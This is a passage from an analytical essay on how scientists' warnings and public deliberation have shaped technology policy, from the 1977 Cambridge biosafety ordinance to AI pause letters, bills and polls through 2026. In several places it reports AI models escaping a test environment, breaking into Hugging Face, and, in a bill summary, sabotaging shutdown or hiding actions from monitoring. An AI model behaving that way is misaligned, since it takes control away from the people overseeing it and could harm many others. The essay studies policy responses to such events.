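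A few years later companies were choosing Cambridge. Biogen settled there rather than in neighbouring towns because, as an internal document put it, "the battle […] has been fought". The Genetics Institute had tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after residents objected and local politicians considered a complete ban. It opened in Boston and then moved to Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008) also concluded in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strictest biosafety ordinance in the country had unexpectedly helped to keep the industry in Cambridge. Companies could plan more easily when the rules were known than when the next public meeting might change them.

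AI companies might value settled rules too, though they are less tied to one place. Biogen's advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, whereas an AI developer can rent computers in another country without moving its staff.

The fullest recent argument for gradual reform is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and institutions will set the pace of change. They criticise two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and includes both company heads and opponents of the industry who focus on slowing it down. The second wants to protect existing institutions from disruption. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues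 want people to ask whether trials could become faster and remain safe.

They would also invest in resilience, which means making society better able to withstand whatever effects AI has. Better security for hospital computers is useful whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign government or a model that has escaped its test environment. Nobody would regret such measures if the danger turned out to be small. A long halt, by contrast, could be regretted. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI proved to be an ordinary technology.

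The uncertainty is also a reason against slow reform, which would be a serious mistake if AI proved not to be ordinary. Much depends on whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But AI can accelerate research without doing all of it, and METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time" to shape it. They object when keeping things as they are becomes the aim, as they think it has for some opponents of self-driving cars. That objection would be hard to make against a pause with a short time limit and a definite task for institutions.

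### Talk about a technology already in use

A public discussion without a pause may change nothing, because people may already rely on the technology by the time the citizens report their conclusions, as Collingridge's dilemma implies.

Face recognition in Britain is a fairly good test of whether a pause and a public discussion need each other. In July 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, called for a moratorium until the country had settled the conditions for responsible use. It then surveyed the public and found that most people wanted tighter limits. In slides on the survey, the institute reported support for a pause on sales "so that the public can be consulted about its use". Its director, Carly Kind, also said in Identity Week's *UK group calls for halt to face recognition projects* that a voluntary moratorium by sellers and users would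 allow a better-informed conversation with the public.

The Ada Lovelace Institute organised the public discussion but did not get the pause. Its report, *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), describes how fifty members of the public considered what is and isn't acceptable in the use of biometric technologies, a much broader question than the one Sullivan gave the Cambridge board. Over 60 hours of workshops, which began in Bristol and Manchester and finished online, they questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. They recommended comprehensive legislation, an independent body with real authority, and minimum standards for design and use.

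In January 2020, just before the first workshops, London's Metropolitan Police announced regular use of live face recognition. The institute also commissioned a legal review led by the barrister Matthew Ryder, which called for a moratorium on biometric surveillance until Parliament replaced inadequate laws, as the Law Gazette reported. The institute's George King then repeated the demand for a moratorium on live face recognition in publicly accessible places. In May 2025, nearly six years after the original call, Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reported that police were still using the technology and that Britain still had no single law governing it.

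The citizens were at least as thorough as those in Cambridge, but the body that convened them had less power. The Cambridge council ordered the halt, appointed the board through its manager and passed the resulting law. The Ada Lovelace Institute could only ask companies and police forces to stop, and then send its findings to a government that had never promised to act on them.

A halt also changes who benefits from delay. Scientists wanted a decision as soon as possible while P3 research was suspended, whereas police forces that were free to use face recognition lost nothing if Parliament took another year. This is probably the best reason to combine a pause with a public discussion, and it applies however fast the technology is moving.

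Public discussion can sometimes work without a pause. The FBI dropped its proposed tracking feature in 1988 after computer scientists criticized it, but nobody had to give up anything they were already using. The Court of Appeal did restrain a technology already in use, because South Wales Police had to obey its ruling. A government that wants discussion without a pause could get some of a pause's effect by issuing permits that expire unless legislators renew them, since the technology's users would then need a decision as much as its critics do.

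### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

There are at least four ways to test for the "strong public buy-in" that the 2025 statement left undefined.

| Test | What would count as buy-in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | A large majority of a representative sample says yes | Many people answer without having studied the question, and the wording affects the result |
| Vote | A majority says yes in a referendum | One yes or no has to cover every condition |
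| Law | An elected legislature permits development | Legislators may follow their party or a powerful industry |
| Assembly | Randomly chosen citizens approve after hearing evidence | Other citizens did not elect them and may not accept the result |

A poll is the cheapest test and the easiest to repeat, so it could at least show whether public support was fading. It is a bad final test, because a company could pay for advertising until support reached the required level. A referendum lets every voter take part, but a yes-or-no question such as "Should we build superintelligence?" doesn't let voters say that they would agree only if inspectors could shut it down. Legislators can write such conditions into a law, and members of an assembly can discuss them at length without worrying about re-election.

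In the Cambridge process, citizens worked out the conditions and elected councillors then voted on them. Combining the two steps seems better than using either alone, because councillors could not easily claim that the public knew too little to be consulted, and nobody had to treat a small board as if it were elected.

Someone would also have to decide how much support counts as "strong", and the choice matters most when opinion is divided. Suppose that 55% of people favour resuming development and 45% oppose it. If resuming requires 60% support, the halt continues against the majority's wishes, whereas development resumes if 60% is needed to keep the halt. Supporters of the statement can defend the stricter rule for resuming by arguing that a mistake might be irreversible, but they should do so openly, because the rule lets a minority block what most people want.

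It is also hard to decide which countries' publics should count. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population, so even unanimous approval in both would leave most of the people at risk without a say. Requiring a majority in every country would give each country a veto. An international treaty open to all governments is a more practical test, though many governments do not answer to their voters.

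Consent may also need renewing. Cambridge had approved only research, so the city had to pass a new ordinance in 1981 when Biogen wanted to grow modified bacteria on a larger scale for manufacturing. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to a full public review every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars and did not want the city to be able to withdraw permission at any moment. They compromised on an annual inspection. With superintelligence the same conflict would be worse. Investors would want lasting permission, but the public could not safely rely on being able to withdraw it, because a legislature's decision would not stop a system that had escaped control.

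## Effects on policy and public opinion

The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 plainly came from the citizens' report. Few warnings about AI have such a clear link to what governments did next. Officials have often acted after scientists spoke up, but they were usually also reacting to an election, a new product or an accident.

### How to show influence

Timing is the easiest thing to check, but it is better for ruling out influence than for proving it. A letter can't have prompted a bill introduced the week before, and even a bill introduced the week after may be unrelated. If members of a legislature introduce fifty AI bills a year at random times, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will appear in the two weeks after any given letter, even if no legislator has read it. Long delays also make influence hard to prove because much else happens in the meantime, as it did in the eleven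 years between the researchers' letter on autonomous weapons and the UN decision to draft rules.

The evidence of influence is stronger when an official document cites a letter or adopts a proposal so distinctive that it could hardly have come from anywhere else. But officials also cite scientists to support decisions they have already made.

Decision-makers sometimes explain why they acted. They know their reasons better than anyone else does, but they also have an image to protect. A minister would rather credit a national academy than a frightening headline, and a company its principles than an embarrassing accident.

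The hardest test is to ask what would probably have happened anyway. Plans that officials had already made are the best guide to this.

Scientists can also influence a decision without being the reason for it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together. Proposals may go unused for years until an accident or an election creates an opportunity. On this account, a scientist who has a good draft ready may shape a law that became possible because of an accident.

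### The automation commission, 1964–66

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, apparently a success for the early critics. Five months before, a group including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal had sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They predicted that computers and automatic machines would break the link between work and income, a change they called "cybernation", a term derived from Wiener's cybernetics. One of the commission's members was Walter Reuther, the union president whom Wiener had warned in 1949.

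Congress would probably have set up a commission on automation without any warning from scientists. President Kennedy had already proposed one in July 1963, during a dispute over whether diesel locomotives still needed firemen. American unemployment had reached about 7% in 1961, and politicians could see that factories were shedding workers.

In its February 1966 report, the commission also rejected the most alarming forecasts. It found that output per hour of work had grown by about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% since. At the higher rate, output per hour doubles in about 22 years instead of 35, which is a real change but far from an end to employment. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and that the government could keep unemployment low by maintaining demand. By then unemployment had fallen below 4%. Reuther and two other union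 leaders on the commission complained that the report lacked urgency.

The critics may have helped put automation on the agenda, but they did not persuade the commission. The commission also failed to persuade Congress of its boldest ideas, including public jobs for people who could find no other work and a guaranteed minimum income for families.

### The Royal Society's easy advice

The Royal Society had more success in 2017, when it published the report for which it had commissioned the Ipsos MORI study. The Society advised against a law or regulator for machine learning as a whole. It wanted each sector to deal with its own problems, with medical regulators handling diagnosis and transport regulators handling cars. Participants in the public dialogue had also found it hard to imagine one set of rules for every use, but this doesn't show that they caused the Society to give that advice.

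In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, jointly recommended a new body to oversee how people manage and use data. The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that November. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with the Royal Society among its partners. The Society can therefore reasonably claim to have helped create the institute, which later called for a moratorium on face recognition.

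The evidence that the two academies led the government to create its centre is weaker. A House of Commons committee had asked for a standing commission on AI in October 2016, and the Conservative manifesto of May 2017 promised a commission on data use and ethics. The academies probably influenced what the centre would do more than whether it would exist. The government never gave the centre the legal powers it had discussed, and in 2024 renamed it as a unit for promoting the responsible adoption of technology.

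In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and preferred to rely on existing regulators. The Royal Society had given evidence to the committee and had said nearly the same thing a year earlier. But many others among the more than 200 organisations and people who sent evidence had also said this, including companies with an interest in avoiding new rules. Advice against passing a law is also easy to follow, since it requires no action from the government. British ministers still preferred the sector-by-sector approach in a policy paper on AI published in March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause.

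### What followed the 2023 letter

The best evidence that the pause letter influenced anyone in government is an open letter published in reply in April 2023 by twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. They thought some of the institute's statements were alarmist but shared its concern about the speed of change. They promised rules for very powerful general-purpose AI and asked the American and European presidents to call a world summit. The pause letter was not the origin of the promised rules, however, because EU governments had already added general-purpose AI to their version of the bill in December 2022.

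American senators discussed the letter at a hearing in May 2023. The witnesses included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed it, and Sam Altman, who said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This was consistent with the six-month pause the letter requested, but Altman did not cite the letter as the reason, and in April he had said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next major model, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.

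In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models. The British government's March paper had mostly been about helping the industry grow, but by June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a summit on safety. In those three months the pause letter came out, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Sunak also met all three company heads in May. The letter probably contributed to the change in policy, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other events.

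President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs to the government, much as the letter had asked governments to track large pools of computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American institute survived in a different form, and by autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could weaken the independence that made the institute useful.

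The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had even less visible effect at first. No leading company changed its plans, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

### Washington and the pacing letter

American policy had begun to shift before employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that officials spent months preparing an order to put AI models through an extended government review. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, persuaded Trump to scrap it in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those unhappy with the decision, and worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Trump signed another order in June, and its 60-day deadline was about to expire when the letter appeared, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic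 CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. The letter therefore cannot explain the June order, and Bessent's reported reason for wanting more oversight was closer to ordinary computer security than to the automation of AI research.

The companies committed to little in their first replies. OpenAI posted that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic welcomed the letter and pointed to its own research. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment.

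Much of the public heard a stronger request than the employees had made. Gold told CNN's audience in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the employees had urged the government to slow AI down. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* gave the same impression. This coverage may have helped spread the idea of a slowdown, but it makes the letter's effect harder to judge because people were often responding to a request it did not make.

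Altman was in Washington that week and met the national cyber director and the commerce secretary. A week later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". Outsiders can't see these measures, so they can't test whether a letter influenced them.

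President Trump responded publicly on 14 September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. In a reply quoted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, Sacks supported any company that thought its unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He opposed suspending competition law to let them agree on a pace.

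Sacks was right that nothing prevented a company from slowing its own work, and Anthropic later did so a little. But his reply left out the problem the employees had described, that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. A rule against joint action makes that problem worse.

### A voluntary accord

Two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control they accepted:

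1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no legal requirements, though according to its text, laws might eventually make sense.

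The accord went further than the administration had seemed willing to go in mid-September. It supports outside evaluation, one of the things Amodei and other advocates of pacing had asked for, but sets no limit on the speed of development for evaluators to enforce. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

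In early October the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the task force had 120 days to finish its analysis, which would put the deadline around the beginning of February 2027. The analysis is an expert study, the remedy that governments and scientists have agreed on most easily since 1972.

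### The kill switch and other bills

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), five days before the pacing letter, so the bill can't be a result of the letter. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* links it to the disclosure that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. A bill with revenue thresholds and graded emergency measures probably took more than a few days to write, so the break-in may have done more to speed up the bill than to prompt it.

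The bill would require developers, not the government, to keep the ability to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. The homeland security secretary could order such steps after an incident, for example if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage by behaving in ways nobody intended. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and officials could inspect the company to check compliance.

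The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, are offered to outside users, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. These limits protect small firms, but a literal reading of the bill might leave out the models that broke in during the Hugging Face incident, because they were still being tested. The bill could also leave out a laboratory's most dangerous model if the laboratory kept it for its own research.

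WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several other proposals. The Frontier Act, also introduced in July, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore impose a moratorium, but only in an emergency. Another bill would have the US standards agency develop ways to identify and control AI agents.

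Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill uses the 2025 statement's term, "superintelligence", but drops its two conditions for lifting the prohibition. It also defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human abilities, so it would prohibit more than the statement's 134,000 signatories had asked for.

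None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said the November elections had made a law more likely but still difficult. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it might need as many as 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thought Congress could do more in the meantime by attaching measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the defence budget, and by questioning company staff under oath.

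### What the companies did

In July, a technology reporter told CBS News that OpenAI had "not actually slowed down the pace", regardless of what Altman said. By late September, OpenAI had halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one of them escaped its test environment and reached the open internet, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. The company said it had paused before and expected to do so again. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed its safety requirements.

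Altman described this on television as "pacing our progress", using the vocabulary of the July letter, but the company said it stopped because of the escape. The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI delayed its latest model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. That is quite good evidence that scientists changed a company's decision, since the company said so and gave something up by delaying. The researchers did this from inside the company, by objecting to a particular model.

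Anthropic postponed its next model's main training from November to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard of safety and said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it. This fits the argument he had been making since September. The delay does not show that the July letter influenced Anthropic, because Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed the letter and may have held the same opinion all along.

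*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or could check when training began. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risks to investors in its share sale documents. The newsletter accepted that the company had probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. That legal risk makes the October disclosure better evidence than the November essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time.

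Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. In 2025 neither Altman nor Amodei had signed the statement against building superintelligence. A year later both men were publicly discussing how to limit it, although neither proposed giving it up.

### Beijing and Brussels

The nearest thing to the international effort the employees had asked for came in September, when the United States and China agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was unenthusiastic and asked reporters why he would want to do anything while America was leading. After the two presidents met again in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway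 model for an attack, but it would not help either side verify that the other had slowed down, which was the purpose of the tools in the letter.

The EU has maintained that its AI Act is enough. Since August 2025 the developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can also order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

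The EU's confidence in the Act is understandable, since it is the only one of these responses that already binds the companies by law. But the Commission designed the original proposal in 2021 as product regulation, and the Act's strongest penalties concern what companies sell in Europe. A company in California could lose access to that market and still train a more powerful model for its own use, which is the kind of internal research the pacing letter was about.

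### Break-ins, jobs and data centres

The July break-in is the most obvious rival explanation for what happened in 2026. Comparing the three calls gives some support to it:

| Call | Signatures | Recent accident caused by AI? | Did a leading developer halt or delay training within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 31,810 | No comparable one | No |
| October 2025 | 134,015 | No comparable one | No |
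| July 2026 | About 1,300 | Yes, days earlier | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The smallest petition preceded the largest changes, so the number of signatures evidently did not determine a petition's effect. Three cases can't settle the question, though, and the 2026 letter also differed in that its signatories worked for the companies, which could ignore thirty thousand outsiders more easily than their own chief scientists.

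According to Wiblin, the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Wiblin follows the subject closely but also campaigns on it, and he does not quote any legislators who changed their minds. If he is right, Coxon's resignation may have influenced Congress more than a carefully worded letter from over a thousand colleagues.

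The break-in's effect depended partly on the earlier warnings. A cyberattack by software could have passed for an ordinary security failure, and some experts, such as Yann LeCun, thought recent incidents were mostly that. Others saw a first case of machines escaping control, partly because scientists had been describing that danger since Wiener. The bills of 2026 also drew on ideas that advocates had prepared earlier, such as outside audits. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts. Wiblin concluded from it that people should write good legislation now for the weeks after the next shock, when politicians may be much more willing to act and much less careful.

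Other voters were angry about things that hardly appear in the scientists' letters. The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026) reports that many did not want data centres built near them and worried about jobs and their children's education. On 3 November, by CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states and sided against the centres in nearly every one. Opponents talked mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

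These votes restrict the AI industry by law, which none of the three calls achieved. They aren't evidence of support for a moratorium on AI, since a resident who objects to a noisy data center may use a chatbot every day. A company can also build in the next county. But if enough places refuse, a shortage of sites could slow the training of large models without anyone having decided to slow it. Such a slowdown would come without safety research or a condition for ending it.

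Wiblin guessed that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the governing party in November. That is high for a technology, but it means most new members of Congress won mainly because of other issues.

### What the polls measure

Polls in several countries, using many different questions, show broad support for caution. It matters who ran them, since Pew Research Center and Gallup are established survey organisations, while Rethink Priorities is a research group that has long studied risks from AI, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute ran a survey with the Alan Turing Institute.

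| Source | Sample and date | Question, in outline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 11,004 US adults, December 2022 | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or both equally? | 38% more concerned |
| Pew | 11,201 US adults, July–August 2023 | Same | 52% more concerned |
| Pew | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Same | 50% more concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | Do you support or oppose a pause on AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
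| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or go faster with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK adults, late 2024 | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years before |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | How, if at all, should people develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as fast as possible |

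Pew's question is the most useful for measuring change because its wording stayed the same. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The pause letter appeared in the middle of that period, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT was new to most people. Concern then stayed almost level for two years, through the Bletchley summit and many more warnings, which suggests that letters from scientists were not steadily alarming the public.

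Wording can easily change how popular a pause appears. YouGov asked differently and found noticeably higher support than Rethink Priorities did in the same month, at around 60% or more. When a question mentions that a thousand technology leaders want a pause, respondents also learn what experts supposedly think. Neither poll asked what respondents would give up for a pause, such as a new medical tool or a lead over China.

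The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure, which accompanied the October 2025 statement, combines people who wanted superintelligence only after proof of safety with people who never wanted it. The two groups would disagree if safety were proven. The institute finished the survey more than two weeks before it published the statement, so the result cannot show that the statement persuaded anyone. It does show that many Americans already favoured the campaign's proposal when a pollster explained it to them.

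Wiblin cites more lopsided figures: four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who think it too slow. The first figure matches Gallup's 2025 result, including the support of almost 80% of Republicans, so this opinion predates the break-in. The agreement between the parties existed for more than a year without producing a federal law, and politicians can ignore a popular opinion as long as few people vote because of it.

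### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Timnit Gebru and other critics of the 2023 letter feared that dramatic warnings would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

Researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or described benefits. Participants then said how much various risks worried them.

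People who read headlines warning of AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but stayed about as concerned as before about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests the warnings did not distract them from those harms. In every group, people were also more worried about present harms than about extinction.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among problems. The experiments were large, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. But participants read only a few headlines, which is very different from hearing the same warning for three years, and they did not have to choose between problems.

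Governments have to choose which subjects to take up because committees and summits have limited time. Before the Bletchley meeting in 2023, more than a hundred trade unions, charities and researchers protested that its focus on distant risks left out the workers and communities AI already affected. Sunak's government had built the agenda around frontier models. But Biden's order of the same week covered both housing discrimination and the reporting of giant training runs, so one subject need not crowd out the other. To find out how often one does, researchers would have to study how legislators and officials spend their time, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with members of the public could not measure.
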